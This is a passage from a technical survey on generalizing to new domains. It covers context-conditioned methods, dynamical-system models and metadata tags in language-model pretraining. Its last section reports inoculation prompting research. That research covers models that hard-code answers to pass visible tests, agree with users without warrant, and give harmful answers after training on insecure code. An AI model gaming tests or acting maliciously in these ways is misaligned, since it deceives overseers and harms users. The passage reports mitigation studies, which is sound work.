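The bound applies only if the model is right about how users choose in each environment and the facts about new users also occurred in training. If every combination of facts is at most B times as common in use as in training, the bound is B times the average error in inferring the environment for training users. There is no bound for a combination that never occurred in training. The result therefore covers changes in how common known situations are, such as a higher share of weekend orders, but not new kinds of situations.

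Wang and colleagues tested CILER on simulated data, on orders from the Chinese delivery service Meituan and on Yelp reviews. They separated the Meituan data into weekdays and weekends, and the Yelp data by region. The table gives recall, the percentage of a user's actual choices that appeared among the model's top suggestions. They used the top 20 suggestions for the simulated data and the top 100 for the other two datasets.

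| Model | Simulated | Meituan | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best competing method | 14.8 | 5.8 | 19.9 |
| CILER | 16.3 | 7.3 | 20.5 |
| CILER, environment not tied to user facts | 15.3 | 6.7 | 18.6 |
| CILER, without a filter on the final features | 14.3 | 7.2 | 19.3 |

Tying the environment to the user's facts helped on all three datasets. But on the simulated data and Meituan, the model beat the best competitor even without this link, so part of its advantage comes from something else. On the simulated data, the filter, which is not part of the theory, mattered more than the link.

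### With a summary of unlabelled inputs

Dubey and colleagues append a new domain's average feature vector to the features of each of its images, and a small two-layer network predicts the object from the combined vector. The table shows percentage accuracy in training domains and new domains, for photographs from different countries (Geo-YFCC) and for the artificial ImageNet domains.

| Dataset | Known domains, pooled | Known domains, with vector | New domains, pooled | New domains, with vector |
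|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geo-YFCC | 28.5 | 28.3 | 22.4 | 23.4 |
| Artificial ImageNet domains | 70.9 | 73.4 | 53.7 | 56.1 |

The vector did not help in known countries, but it helped in new domains on both datasets, unlike the learned vectors for annotators. A likely reason is that the model computes a new country's vector the same way as a known country's.

The ImageNet domains also show one way unlabelled inputs can help. These domains differ only in which objects are common. Each has 100 common categories with 350 training images apiece, and the other 400 categories have a tenth as many. How common a category is affects the best label for an unclear image. Suppose a blurred photograph fits "church" twice as well as "temple". In a country with five times as many pictures of temples as churches, it is still more likely to show a temple, by 5 to 2. A batch of unlabelled photographs can reveal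 that temples are common there. Consistent with this explanation, the vector's advantage was larger when the categories were less balanced. It averaged about 3.5 points when rare categories had less than 5% as many images as common ones, and 1.8 points when the imbalance was milder.

On the five smaller benchmarks, Dubey and colleagues also combined conditioning with CORAL, a loss that makes domains look alike. The combination averaged 64.7%, compared with 64.1% for conditioning alone and 63.8% for CORAL alone. These differences are about as large as the uncertainty in the averages. The context in these tests was up to 200 of the test images, so using the method this way requires a batch of images before the first prediction.

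*Adaptive risk minimization* (ARM), by Marvin Zhang and colleagues, also uses an average of unlabelled inputs, but it trains the network that produces this summary together with the predictor on the final task, as Müller and colleagues do. One convolutional network turns each context image into features, which ARM averages. ARM then appends the average, as extra channels, to the colour channels of the image to be classified, and a second network predicts the label.

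Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, object that an average dilutes information from individual inputs. Suppose a model has to classify a stroke as a 1 or a 7, and the context contains 100 other characters by the same writer. If only three of them are sevens, only those three show whether the writer puts a bar through a seven. They count for just 3% of an average over all 100 characters, so the model would do better to use them directly.

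### In-context risk minimization

The method that Gupta and colleagues propose, *in-context risk minimization* (ICRM), keeps the context inputs separate. It uses a transformer of the GPT-2 family, which can give each earlier input a different weight depending on the input it is trying to label. Each training step has three parts:

1. Choose a training domain at random and draw t labelled examples from it.
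2. Convert the inputs x₁, …, x_t into features and pass them to the transformer as a sequence. For each input x_j, the transformer predicts a label from x_j and the inputs before it. It never receives the labels.
3. Compare every prediction with the true label, add up the t losses and adjust the parameters to reduce the total.

The total loss for one sequence is

Σ_j loss( h(x_j ; x₁, …, x_{j−1}), y_j ).

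In use, the model receives unlabelled inputs from the new domain one at a time. It predicts the first label from the first input alone, and each later label from the current input with the earlier inputs as context. Its parameters stay fixed. Dubey and colleagues' method, by contrast, needs a batch of inputs before it can start predicting.

The sum also includes the first input, which has an empty context. ICRM is therefore trained with every context length from zero to t − 1, much as a model whose descriptors are randomly hidden is trained both with and without them.

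### What the theorems about ICRM guarantee

Gupta and colleagues first show that the ideal ICRM model without context is the same as the pooled model. For cross-entropy, the average loss at one position in the sequence is

H(Y | X, C) + E[KL( P(Y | X, C) ‖ h(X; C) )],

where C is the context and H(Y | X, C) is the uncertainty about the label that remains when both input and context are known. The model can change only the second term, and this is zero when it predicts P(Y | X, C). With an empty context, the prediction is P(Y | X), which is the pooled model's.

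As the context grows, the ideal model's loss approaches H(Y | X, D), the loss of the best predictor for that particular domain. This result, their Theorem 1, assumes that some function of the input and the context converges to the domain features that matter for the label. The assumption fails for the two clinics, because no amount of unlabelled data from a clinic shows which clinic it is. The theorem is also limited to contexts from training domains or from other domains in the same population.

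Under Theorem 2, even one context input lowers the loss, and each further input lowers it more. This requires that the inputs depend on the domain and that the label depend directly on both the input and the domain. The theorem must also exclude cases where context separates only domains that agree about the label. The three-domain example from Müller and colleagues is one such case, where both dependence conditions hold but context does not lower the loss.

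The guarantee is narrower for domains unlike those in training. Theorem 3 assumes that each of two labels has its own bell-shaped cluster of inputs, and that the positions, shapes and sizes of the clusters vary between domains. A long unlabelled context reveals where the two clusters are, but not which cluster has which label. The model has to infer this from the training domains. Gupta and colleagues specify when the inference is right by giving every training domain a mirror image in which the two labels have swapped clusters. The guarantee covers a new domain if it is closer to some training domain than to any mirror image.

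Suppose the only training domain has label 0 centred at 0 and label 1 centred at 4, and all clusters have the same size and width. Its mirror image has label 0 at 4 and label 1 at 0. A new domain with label 0 at 100 and label 1 at 104 is slightly nearer to the training domain than to the mirror image, so the guarantee covers it. In this example, the guarantee holds whenever label 1's cluster is to the right of label 0's, however far both have moved. If the new domain instead has label 0 at 5 and label 1 at 1, it is nearer to the mirror image, and a model that follows the nearest training domain gets nearly every label wrong. A new domain can therefore differ greatly from the training domains if the labels keep their arrangement, but even a small change makes the method fail if it reverses that arrangement.

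The theorem proves only that a suitable algorithm exists, not that training ICRM will find it. The published version of the paper (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2024) adds that the result holds in the limit of infinitely long contexts.

Context can also correct the weight that a model gives to the input itself. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, the label is

y = α · x₁ + β · μ₂ + noise,

where μ₂ is the average of a second feature, x₂, in the domain. Let α be 1 and β be 2. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1 within a domain and a covariance of 0.5, that x₁ averages zero everywhere, and that μ₂ has a variance of 1 across domains. A pooled linear model doesn't receive μ₂, so it uses x₂ as a substitute. Its best weights are 1.14 for x₂ and 0.43 for x₁, less than half the true weight of 1. A model that can estimate μ₂ from context can learn the correct weights, which are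 the same in every domain. Giving the model information about the domain can thus reveal a stable relation that is invisible in the inputs alone.

### Where ICRM's gains come from

Gupta and colleagues compared the methods on four image tasks. The published version repeats the figures for all four. The table gives the average percentage accuracy in new domains for different numbers of context inputs.

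| Task | Pooled model | ARM, none | ARM, 100 | ICRM, none | ICRM, 25 | ICRM, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting by new writers | 79.3 | 49.5 | 84.6 | 78.7 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Digits at new angles | 94.2 | 36.5 | 95.5 | 93.6 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 68.6 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 90.8 |
| Photographs with new kinds of damage | 31.8 | 30.8 | 31.0 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 39.2 |

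The handwriting results agree well with the theory. Without context, ICRM was about as accurate as the pooled model, and 25 unlabelled characters raised its accuracy by 8.5 points. Another 75 characters added only 0.6 points. Accuracy for the hardest writer rose from 59.8% without context to 70.6% with 100 characters. ARM also gained from context but performed very badly without it, probably because its training never included an empty context. A system that must label the first input from a new domain therefore needs either training that includes empty contexts or a pooled model to fall back on.

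On the tumour slides, by contrast, ICRM was 23 points better than the pooled model before it received any context, and adding 100 slides from the new hospital slightly lowered its accuracy. Its initial advantage therefore cannot come from knowledge of the hospital. The theorem about empty contexts does not predict this advantage either. It describes ideal models on inputs like those in training, and two models that make the same predictions on those inputs may make different ones at a new hospital.

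In the 2023 version, Gupta and colleagues tested whether grouping the context by domain matters. They trained a second ICRM model on sequences that mixed examples from all training domains, then tested both models with context from a single new domain.

| Task | Trained on one domain at a time: none | Trained on one domain at a time: 100 | Trained on mixed domains: none | Trained on mixed domains: 100 |
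|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 78.7 | 87.8 | 77.6 | 80.9 |
| Rotated digits | 93.6 | 96.2 | 88.9 | 92.7 |
| Tumour slides | 92.0 | 90.8 | 92.9 | 90.7 |
| Damaged photographs | 38.3 | 39.2 | 38.4 | 39.3 |

On handwriting, ICRM beat the pooled model by 8.5 points with 100 characters, and grouping accounts for 6.9 of those points. This is good evidence that ICRM learned to use the writer's other characters. On the tumour slides and damaged photographs, the mixed version did as well as the grouped one, so the large gains on these two tasks don't come from learning what images from one hospital, or with one kind of damage, have in common.

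Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context gives the network better image features, which remain useful without context. For example, a model may learn by comparing a slide with others of the same class, and a mixed sequence also contains such slides. They also trained the same transformer without any context, and it did no better than the original pooled model on three of the four tasks. On the tumour slides, however, it scored 50.1%, about what guessing would achieve when two labels are equally common. That run evidently learned nothing useful for the new hospital, so it is a weak test of whether the transformer itself explains the gain.

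The comparison also included TENT, a test-time adaptation method that adjusts some of a model's parameters on unlabelled inputs to make its predictions more confident. With 100 inputs, TENT raised accuracy on the tumour slides from 67.9% to 89.4%, almost as high as ICRM's. On the damaged photographs it lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 2.1%, so adjusting parameters to increase confidence can make a model much less accurate.

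The four tasks mostly test changes in how inputs look. In the published version, Gupta and colleagues leave for later work the case where the link between a feature and the label changes between domains. They also warn that a model may use context to rely more on misleading features that happen to predict the label well in some domains.

### With a few labelled examples

Labels provide direct evidence of how a domain's labelling rule differs from others. Suppose that the labels are numbers and that domains differ only by an offset, as in a numerical version of the model by Slavutsky and Blei. Let the offsets have a variance of τ² across domains, and let individual labels have a variance of σ² around the domain's true prediction. After n labelled examples, the best estimate of the new domain's offset is

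n · τ² / (n · τ² + σ²) · (average difference between the labels and the shared predictions).

The fraction keeps the estimate close to zero when there are few labels. The expected squared error of the estimated offset is τ²σ² / (n · τ² + σ²). With τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, the error is 1 without labels, 0.5 with four labels and 0.1 with 36. A few labels reduce the error a lot because the model has only one number left to learn.

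Models of physical systems can apply the same idea to more complicated differences between domains. Each system is a domain, and the task is to predict how its state will change. Labels are easy to get because a recording of the system contains each state and what happened next.

CoDA, which Kirchmeyer and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives each system e a short *context vector* ξ_e and sets the parameters of its neural network to

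θ_e = θ + W · ξ_e.

Training on several systems determines θ and the matrix W, which all systems share, and a separate vector ξ for each training system. For a new system, the method keeps θ and W fixed and adjusts only ξ until the network reproduces the available recording. If the network has 10,000 parameters and ξ has two entries, the recording has to determine two numbers instead of 10,000.

The columns of W represent the ways in which the training systems differed, and this limits what the method can fit. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of predators and prey, the number of prey m changes at the rate

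dm/dt = α · m − β · m · n,

where n is the number of predators. Suppose that α was 1 in every training system and only β varied. If a new system has 10 prey and 5 predators, and the prey decline at a rate of 15, then 10 − 50β = −15 and β is 0.5. One measurement is enough. But if α is really 1.5 in the new system and β is 0.6, the rate is also −15, and the method still infers that β is 0.5. With 10 prey and one predator, it then predicts growth at a rate of 5, whereas the true rate is 9. A context vector fits a new system well only if that system differs from the others in ways that the training systems also differed.

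Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System*, tested CoDA and a related method, LEADS, which adds a separate network for each system to a shared one. They trained the models on nine systems of predators and prey, three of chemicals that react and spread, and four of fluid flow. They then fitted only the system-specific part to two new systems of each kind.

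The table gives the mean squared error in the new systems, multiplied by 10,000. The CoDA figures are for the version with a squared penalty. "Pooled" means the model treated all training recordings as coming from one system. "Inferred" means an algorithm grouped the recordings by system, and "true" means the researchers supplied the correct groups.

| System and method | Pooled | Inferred | True |
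|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey, LEADS | 416 | 5.8 | 16.7 |
| Predators and prey, CoDA | 410 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Chemicals, LEADS | 4.6 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Chemicals, CoDA | 27.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Fluids, LEADS | 125 | 75 | 116 |
| Fluids, CoDA | 129 | 97 | 73 |

Giving CoDA the true groups reduced its error by a factor of about 800 for predators and prey, 13 for chemicals and less than 2 for fluids. The pooled version could also adjust its specific part to the new system, but it had not learned how systems differ. So labels from the new domain are much more useful to a model that has learned the differences between training domains.

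With the true groups, CoDA's error was much lower than that of LEADS for predators and prey, where LEADS had to fit a whole network to the new system. For chemicals the two were about equal. Each result averages only five runs, and some of the results varied greatly between runs (the error of 16.7 for LEADS had a standard deviation of 22.6), so the table doesn't show that inferred groups are better than true ones.

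### When nobody recorded the training domains

The inferred groups in the table come from Liu and colleagues' own method, DynaInfer. It applies where recordings come from several systems but nobody noted which recording came from which. The method starts with several randomly initialised networks, one for each supposed system, and repeats two steps:

1. Assign each recording to the network that predicts it with the smallest error.
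2. Retrain the networks on the recordings assigned to them, with the shared part learning from all recordings.

This method resembles k-means clustering, with a network in place of each cluster's centre. For example, if the recordings come from two systems, y = x and y = −x, and two networks start with slopes of 0.5 and −0.2, the first network predicts the y = x recordings better than the second does, and the second predicts the y = −x recordings better. Retraining each network on the recordings it predicts better changes the slopes to 1 and −1.

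Liu and colleagues prove that the total loss never rises from one round to the next if each retraining finds the best parameters. But the procedure can stop at a poor solution. If the networks start with slopes of 0.5 and 3, the first predicts every recording better than the second, so it receives all of them. Its slope then becomes zero, the second network has no data to learn from, and the result is the same as a pooled model. Different starting values can avoid this.

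In their experiments, the inferred groups usually converged to the true ones. In tests on new recordings from the training systems, CoDA's error was nearly the same with inferred groups as with true ones for chemicals, and about a quarter higher for fluids. For predators and prey, it was almost seven times as high, but still about 1/400 of the error with pooled training. The method worked best when the assumed number of systems was correct, and assuming too many did little harm.

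A simpler alternative is to treat every recording as a separate system. With CoDA, this reduced the error in new predator–prey systems from 410 to 16.6 in the table's units. But in Liu and colleagues' results for fluids, it raised CoDA's error from 129 to 243, which contradicts their conclusion that it consistently beats pooling.

DynaInfer depends on each recording containing many observations from one system. With single labelled examples, such as one X-ray per patient, the same procedure could fail badly because one network could learn to answer "pneumonia" every time and the other "no pneumonia". Assigning each X-ray to the network that fits it best would then give no training errors, but the groups would simply match the labels. Choosing the right network for a new X-ray would require already knowing the diagnosis. Recordings of physical systems avoid this problem because the first part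 of a recording can identify the system before the model has to predict the rest.

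## Source tags in language-model training that are absent in use

Developers of language models often know where each training document came from, but people who use the finished model rarely name a source. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of texts, most of which are web pages with a known address. Developers can put the address in front of each page as a tag during training and leave it out when the model is used.

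A tag that is absent in use cannot improve the best possible prediction. Without a tag, that prediction is an average over all the sources the text might have come from, and a flexible enough model with unlimited text would learn it whether or not its training included tags. Any benefit of training with tags must come from helping the model learn more from a limited amount of text.

### Training with web addresses

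Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, call their method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". Each training text starts with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", followed by an empty line and the document. The model reads the tag, but only the document's tokens x₁, x₂, … count in the loss:

loss = − Σ_t log P(x_t | tag, x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

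The first 90% of training uses tags. The last 10%, the cooldown, uses documents without tags so that the model learns to work without them. In early experiments, also training the model to predict the tags slightly worsened its results.

The researchers trained the models on three collections of web pages: DCLM, RefinedWeb and C4. They then tested them on ten sets of questions about knowledge and common sense, using prompts with five solved examples and no tag. The table gives average scores in per cent.

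| Model parameters | Training text | Without tags | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | DCLM, 160 billion tokens | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM, 160 billion tokens | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 3 billion | DCLM, 160 billion tokens | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | DCLM, 80 billion tokens | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb, 160 billion tokens | 53.2 | 54.0 |
| 1.6 billion | C4, 160 billion tokens | 50.5 | 51.6 |

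An ordinary model with 1.6 billion parameters also reached 56.7% when it trained on 240 billion tokens instead of 160 billion. MeCo matched it with 33% less text and computation. This result comes from one model size and one collection.

MeCo did better in all six comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance alone, but the gains are small and uneven. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM, the score rose from 46.0% to 51.2% on OpenBookQA and from 35.2% to 38.5% on TruthfulQA. These two tests account for 85% of the gain in the average score, and scores on three others fell. Extra training text also helped most on the same two tests, although less markedly.

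Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. To estimate random variation, they repeated the last 10% of one ordinary run with three different sets of documents, and the average score varied by about 0.1 points. But the repeats shared the first 90% of training, so separate runs could differ by more.

### What the tag contributes

Further runs with 1.6 billion parameters changed the tag or its schedule.

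| Tag and schedule | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| No tag | 55.7 |
| Site name, 10% cooldown (MeCo) | 56.7 |
| Site name, 30% cooldown | 56.2 |
| Site name, untagged documents mixed in throughout | 56.4 |
| Site name, no untagged documents | 50.3 |
| Full web address | 56.8 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| A random string for each site | 56.7 |
| A short topic written by a language model | 56.6 |

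The model trained only with tags did much worse than an ordinary model when the tag was missing. ARM had the same weakness when it received no context. Including some untagged training prevents this, whether it comes at the end or throughout, for example by hiding descriptors at random.

Random strings worked as well as real site names. A random string only identifies a site, so it could not describe a new one to a model that receives tags in use. Here the model receives none, so a tag only has to show during training which documents belong together. Gao and colleagues suggest two ways this might help. The model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or it may form a better-organised representation of the whole collection. They did not test which is right.

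Topics worked about as well as site names, so the groups don't have to be websites. However, generating the topics took roughly 1,500 GPU hours, about as much as training the model.

### Adding a chosen tag in use

MeCo is designed to work without tags, but users can still add one to steer the model. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable web address for each test, such as "www.factquizmaster.com" for OpenBookQA, without trying alternatives. These addresses raised MeCo's average score from 56.7% to 57.2%, but the ordinary model's only from 55.7% to 55.8%, so most of the effect depends on training with tags.

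The choice of address matters more when the prompt has no solved examples. On a test of common sense, MeCo scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. In another test, the Wikipedia address reduced the toxicity of both models' text, but it reduced MeCo's more than the ordinary model's.

Unlike the gain without tags, this use of a tag depends on its meaning. The name of an invented quiz site can help only if it resembles the names of sites in the training data, and random strings don't resemble them.

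### Text from known grammars

It is hard to check what a model has learned about the sources of web pages, because there is no complete record of how those sources differ. For *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) therefore generated artificial text from grammars they had written.

Each text starts as a single symbol. In each of five rounds, rules replace every symbol with two or three new ones, so the finished text has between 32 and 243 symbols. For each text, the program randomly chooses one of two sets of rules to use in each round. These five choices give 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars, and the grammar serves as the text's source.

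A short prompt may not reveal the grammar. Suppose that in the last round one grammar turns the symbol A into 00 or 01, and the other turns it into 00 or 11, with equal probability in each case. Since 00 could come from either grammar, a prompt produced from a single A leaves the grammar unclear half the time. With five As, this happens only once in 32 texts.

The tag included the first one, three or five of the choices, a number that Higuchi and colleagues call its depth. A tag of depth five identifies the grammar completely, while depth zero means no tag. During training, half of the texts had the tag and half had meaningless filler in its place. In use, all texts had the filler. The models had 12 layers, and the loss excluded the tags.

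### Long and short prompts

The researchers first checked whether a model had inferred the grammar from an untagged text. They left the model unchanged and trained simple linear classifiers, called *probes*, to read the choices from its internal features. Each reading used the average features of five neighbouring tokens and counted as correct only if the probes identified every choice up to a given round. Guessing would succeed half the time for one choice and once in 32 times for all five.

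After five tokens, the probes did little better than guessing on models trained with tags of depth three or five. They did notably better on the model trained without tags. After 50 or 100 tokens, most of this difference had disappeared.

In a second test, each model had to complete a text given its beginning. The table shows the percentage of grammatical results for beginnings of different lengths, with the reported variation.

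| Depth of tag in training | 1 token | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no tag) | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 81.0 ± 5.9 | 83.4 ± 3.6 | 81.6 ± 2.7 | 83.4 ± 1.9 |
| 1 | 20.0 ± 40.0 | 80.2 ± 15.9 | 82.0 ± 6.5 | 88.4 ± 2.7 | 86.0 ± 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 7.2 ± 8.8 | 88.4 ± 3.6 | 87.8 ± 2.9 | 85.6 ± 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 74.0 ± 4.5 | 83.0 ± 3.0 | 82.4 ± 3.4 |

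With five tokens, detailed tags in training reduced the share of grammatical texts from 81% to 7% or less. With 25 tokens, tags of depth one or three raised that share by more than 6 percentage points. The most detailed tag gave no clear benefit at any length.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the same kind of average that describes prediction in a new domain. If x is the prompt, y its continuation and j the hidden grammar, then

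P(y | x) = Σ_j P(j | x) · P(y | x, j).

A model has to learn how likely each grammar is given the prompt, P(j | x), and how texts continue in each grammar, P(y | x, j). Tagged examples teach the model how texts continue but not how to infer the grammar, because the tag already identifies it. The model can benefit from what it learned about continuations when a long prompt makes the grammar easy to infer, but after a short prompt it has to rely on inference that it was trained on less.

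Part of the harm might come from having half as many untagged training texts. But the model with tags of depth one also had half as many, and it did about as well as the untagged model after five tokens, so the amount of detail in the tag must matter too.

Other results fit the explanation less well. All four models had an average next-token loss of 0.887 five tokens into a text, and their losses were almost equal at later positions too. A model that was much worse at inferring the grammar should also be worse at predicting the next token, unless the grammar has little effect on which token comes next. The completion test may exaggerate small differences, since one wrong token can make a whole text ungrammatical.

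The figures for the shortest prompts may also depend on very few distinct completions. One score of 100% and four of 0% would give the value of 20.0 ± 40.0, which could happen if a model always completed the same prompt in the same way. The evidence that detailed tags weaken inference from short texts is still fairly good, because the probes agree with the completions, but the drop from 81% to zero does not reliably indicate the size of the effect in real language models.

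### Which tags help on real text

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They tagged 90% of the documents and mixed in the other 10% untagged throughout training. With full web addresses as tags, the average score on nine tests rose from 46.7% to 47.8% when the prompt contained five solved examples, but only from 46.7% to 46.9% when it contained none. As in the grammar experiments, longer prompts helped, but here the addresses did no clear harm with short prompts.

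The model trained with addresses matched the ordinary model's final score after 60 billion tokens, 40% fewer than the ordinary model needed. However, when Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi tried MeCo itself, it scored 46.7%, the same as ordinary training. They mention differences in the data, the models and the test software as possible reasons. Two research groups have therefore found that adding addresses helps, but only one has found a benefit from MeCo's particular schedule.

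A later paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), used the same set-up to test more kinds of tag. It also placed tags after the document, where the model's predictions of them count in the loss. The table gives the average percentage score on the nine tests when the model is given no tag. Ordinary training scored 46.7%.

| Tag in training | Before the document | After the document |
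|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Educational quality, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Educational quality, finer scale | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 fixed combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five learned tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 | – |

Tags placed before the document helped only when they were detailed. Among quality scores placed after the document, rough ones helped more than precise ones. The researchers suspect that predicting the precise score took too much of the model's capacity. Probing supports this, since the model trained with precise scores represented a document's quality at least as well as the one trained with rough scores, but represented the topic less well.

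The five learned tokens carry no information about a document, yet they gave a 0.4-point improvement, compared with 1.0 for web addresses. Two empty markers alone gave none. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra learned tokens rather than from information about the source. Similarly, FiLM helped just as much without domain labels in the experiment by Monteiro and colleagues.

All these differences are small. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues averaged three runs for every kind of tag that beat ordinary training, but don't report how much the runs varied. Their figures for ordinary training match those in the earlier paper exactly, which suggests they reused a single run. A gain of 0.4 or 0.6 points is hard to judge without knowing how much ordinary runs vary.

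They also tested parts of the web address. The model gave a large weight, called attention, to the opening "https://" when processing the text. But a model trained with only "https://" as the tag scored 46.6%, no better than ordinary training. The site name alone scored 47.2% and the rest of the address 46.9%, both below the 47.7% for the full address. A large attention weight is therefore poor evidence that part of a description helps.

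Combining tags didn't help either, and it can remove the benefit that one tag gives alone. A model trained with both the address and the precise quality score learned faster at first but ended up about as good as one trained ordinarily. In the earlier study, adding the rough score to the address lowered the average from 47.8% to 46.1%.

### Steering with tags that do not speed up training

Training with tags can still make a model steerable when it doesn't improve the model's scores on untagged prompts. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's topic-and-format tags gave no gain when the prompt had no tag, but adding a tag chosen by hand for each test raised the same model's average score from 46.7% to 47.5%.

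Training on both tagged and untagged documents also makes it possible to strengthen a tag's influence. If s(∅) is the model's score for a possible next token without the tag, and s(tag) its score with the tag, the adjusted score is

s(∅) + γ · (s(tag) − s(∅)).

With γ = 0 the tag has no effect, with γ = 1 it has its normal effect, and larger values amplify that effect. For example, if the tag doubles a word's probability from 5% to 10%, γ = 2 doubles it again to 20%, before the program rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%.

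With γ = 1.5 and a tag for health articles, GPT-4o rated the model's continuations of health texts 9.1 out of 10, compared with 8.0 without the tag. An ordinary model given the same tag and γ scored 7.7. For history texts with a quality tag, however, the ordinary model scored higher. Strengthening the tag's effect too much also produces nonsense. For example, with γ = 2 and a tag for fashion blogs, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup".

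### Larger models and later training

It is unclear whether the benefit lasts at larger scale. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gain did not grow steadily with model size. It was smallest for the smallest model, 1.0 point with 1.6 billion parameters, and 0.6 points with both 3 billion and 8 billion. The largest model trained on half as much text as the others, so the comparison across sizes is not exact.

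Some developers use tags in much larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses 11 billion parameters for each token. Its developers put tags for content type, language, domain and source before each training text. At first they trained the model to predict the tags as well. Later they removed the tags from the loss, expecting the model to have learned to use them by then. This shows that tags are practical at this scale, but not how much they help.

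Most people use language models that have been trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Gao and colleagues did not study how tags interact with this further training, and Fan, Hashemi and colleagues left open whether metadata can improve it. A one-point gain measured before the further training could persist, grow or disappear after it, and these experiments do not show which.

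### When the effect should not carry over

Sometimes developers don't want the model to keep what it learned with a tag when the tag is absent, the reverse of the aim so far. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, and the model may learn an unwanted habit from that dataset along with a useful skill. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction to show the unwanted habit to the training examples, then leave that instruction out when the model is in use.

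Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* with mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. They wanted a model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 used both when answering general questions. The researchers then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left the answers unchanged. When tested without the instruction, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was to use capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

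Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted habit less surprising. As an invented example, suppose the original model answers in Spanish 1% of the time without an instruction and 99% of the time with one. A Spanish answer then adds −log 0.01 = 4.6 to the loss without the instruction, but only 0.01 with it. Training with the instruction therefore does little to make the model speak Spanish more often, but the model still has to learn to write in capitals, which the instruction does not mention.

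The researchers tested this explanation by first teaching a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" limited the spread of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" limited the spread of capitals less well than an explicit instruction did. An instruction can thus work through what the model already associates with it.

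This differs from MeCo, where random strings worked as well as real site names. Those strings varied between sites, so the model could use them to tell which documents belonged together. An inoculation instruction that appears in every example can't separate the examples into groups, so it has to affect what the model already expects.

Tan and colleagues also trained a model on a dataset with half its answers in Spanish and half in French. They added the instruction to speak Spanish to the Spanish half only, and the trained model answered in French when the instruction was absent. Here the instruction does distinguish two groups, like a source tag, and every training example without it is in French, so a meaningless marker might have worked as well.

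### Rival explanations and limits

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who developed the same method independently, tested whether any instruction that is present in training and absent in use would limit what carries over. They trained a model on solutions to programming problems that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its expected answer, without solving the problem in general. When the training prompts asked for such solutions, the model cheated less in use. Four unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid the programming language C#, worked much less well, so the difference between the prompts in training and in use does not explain most of the effect.

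Another of their experiments resembles the problem of misleading features in domain generalization. They fine-tuned a model to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating and every other review had a low one. The test data reversed this relation. An instruction that described the misleading relation during training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named a different feature, such as shoe size, did much worse. The method can therefore reduce a model's reliance on a misleading feature, but only if developers know which feature it is.

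The unwanted habit may also remain in the model and appear under other conditions. In one test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure computer code, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in training greatly reduced these answers in use. But some other instructions could still bring them out, including an instruction about writing code, which did not ask for harmful answers and had not appeared in training. The model may therefore have learned the habit but show it only in certain contexts.

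Inoculation can also weaken the skill that developers want to keep. Telling GPT-4.1 to speak Spanish during training made it learn to write in capitals less well, though this did not happen with Qwen2.5-7B. Wichers and colleagues found that in two of six models, inoculation made unwanted behaviour more common when a user asked for it.

Small changes in wording can also matter. In a test where a model learned to agree with users' solutions to mathematics problems, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced unwarranted agreement, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions that bring out the unwanted habit more strongly before fine-tuning usually work better. Wichers and colleagues report correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests, so developers can choose between instructions by measuring how strongly each one brings out the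 habit beforehand.

That criterion can fail when a model refuses the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions meant to elicit harmful advice often failed, possibly because the original model rejected harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings to find a stronger one, which told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

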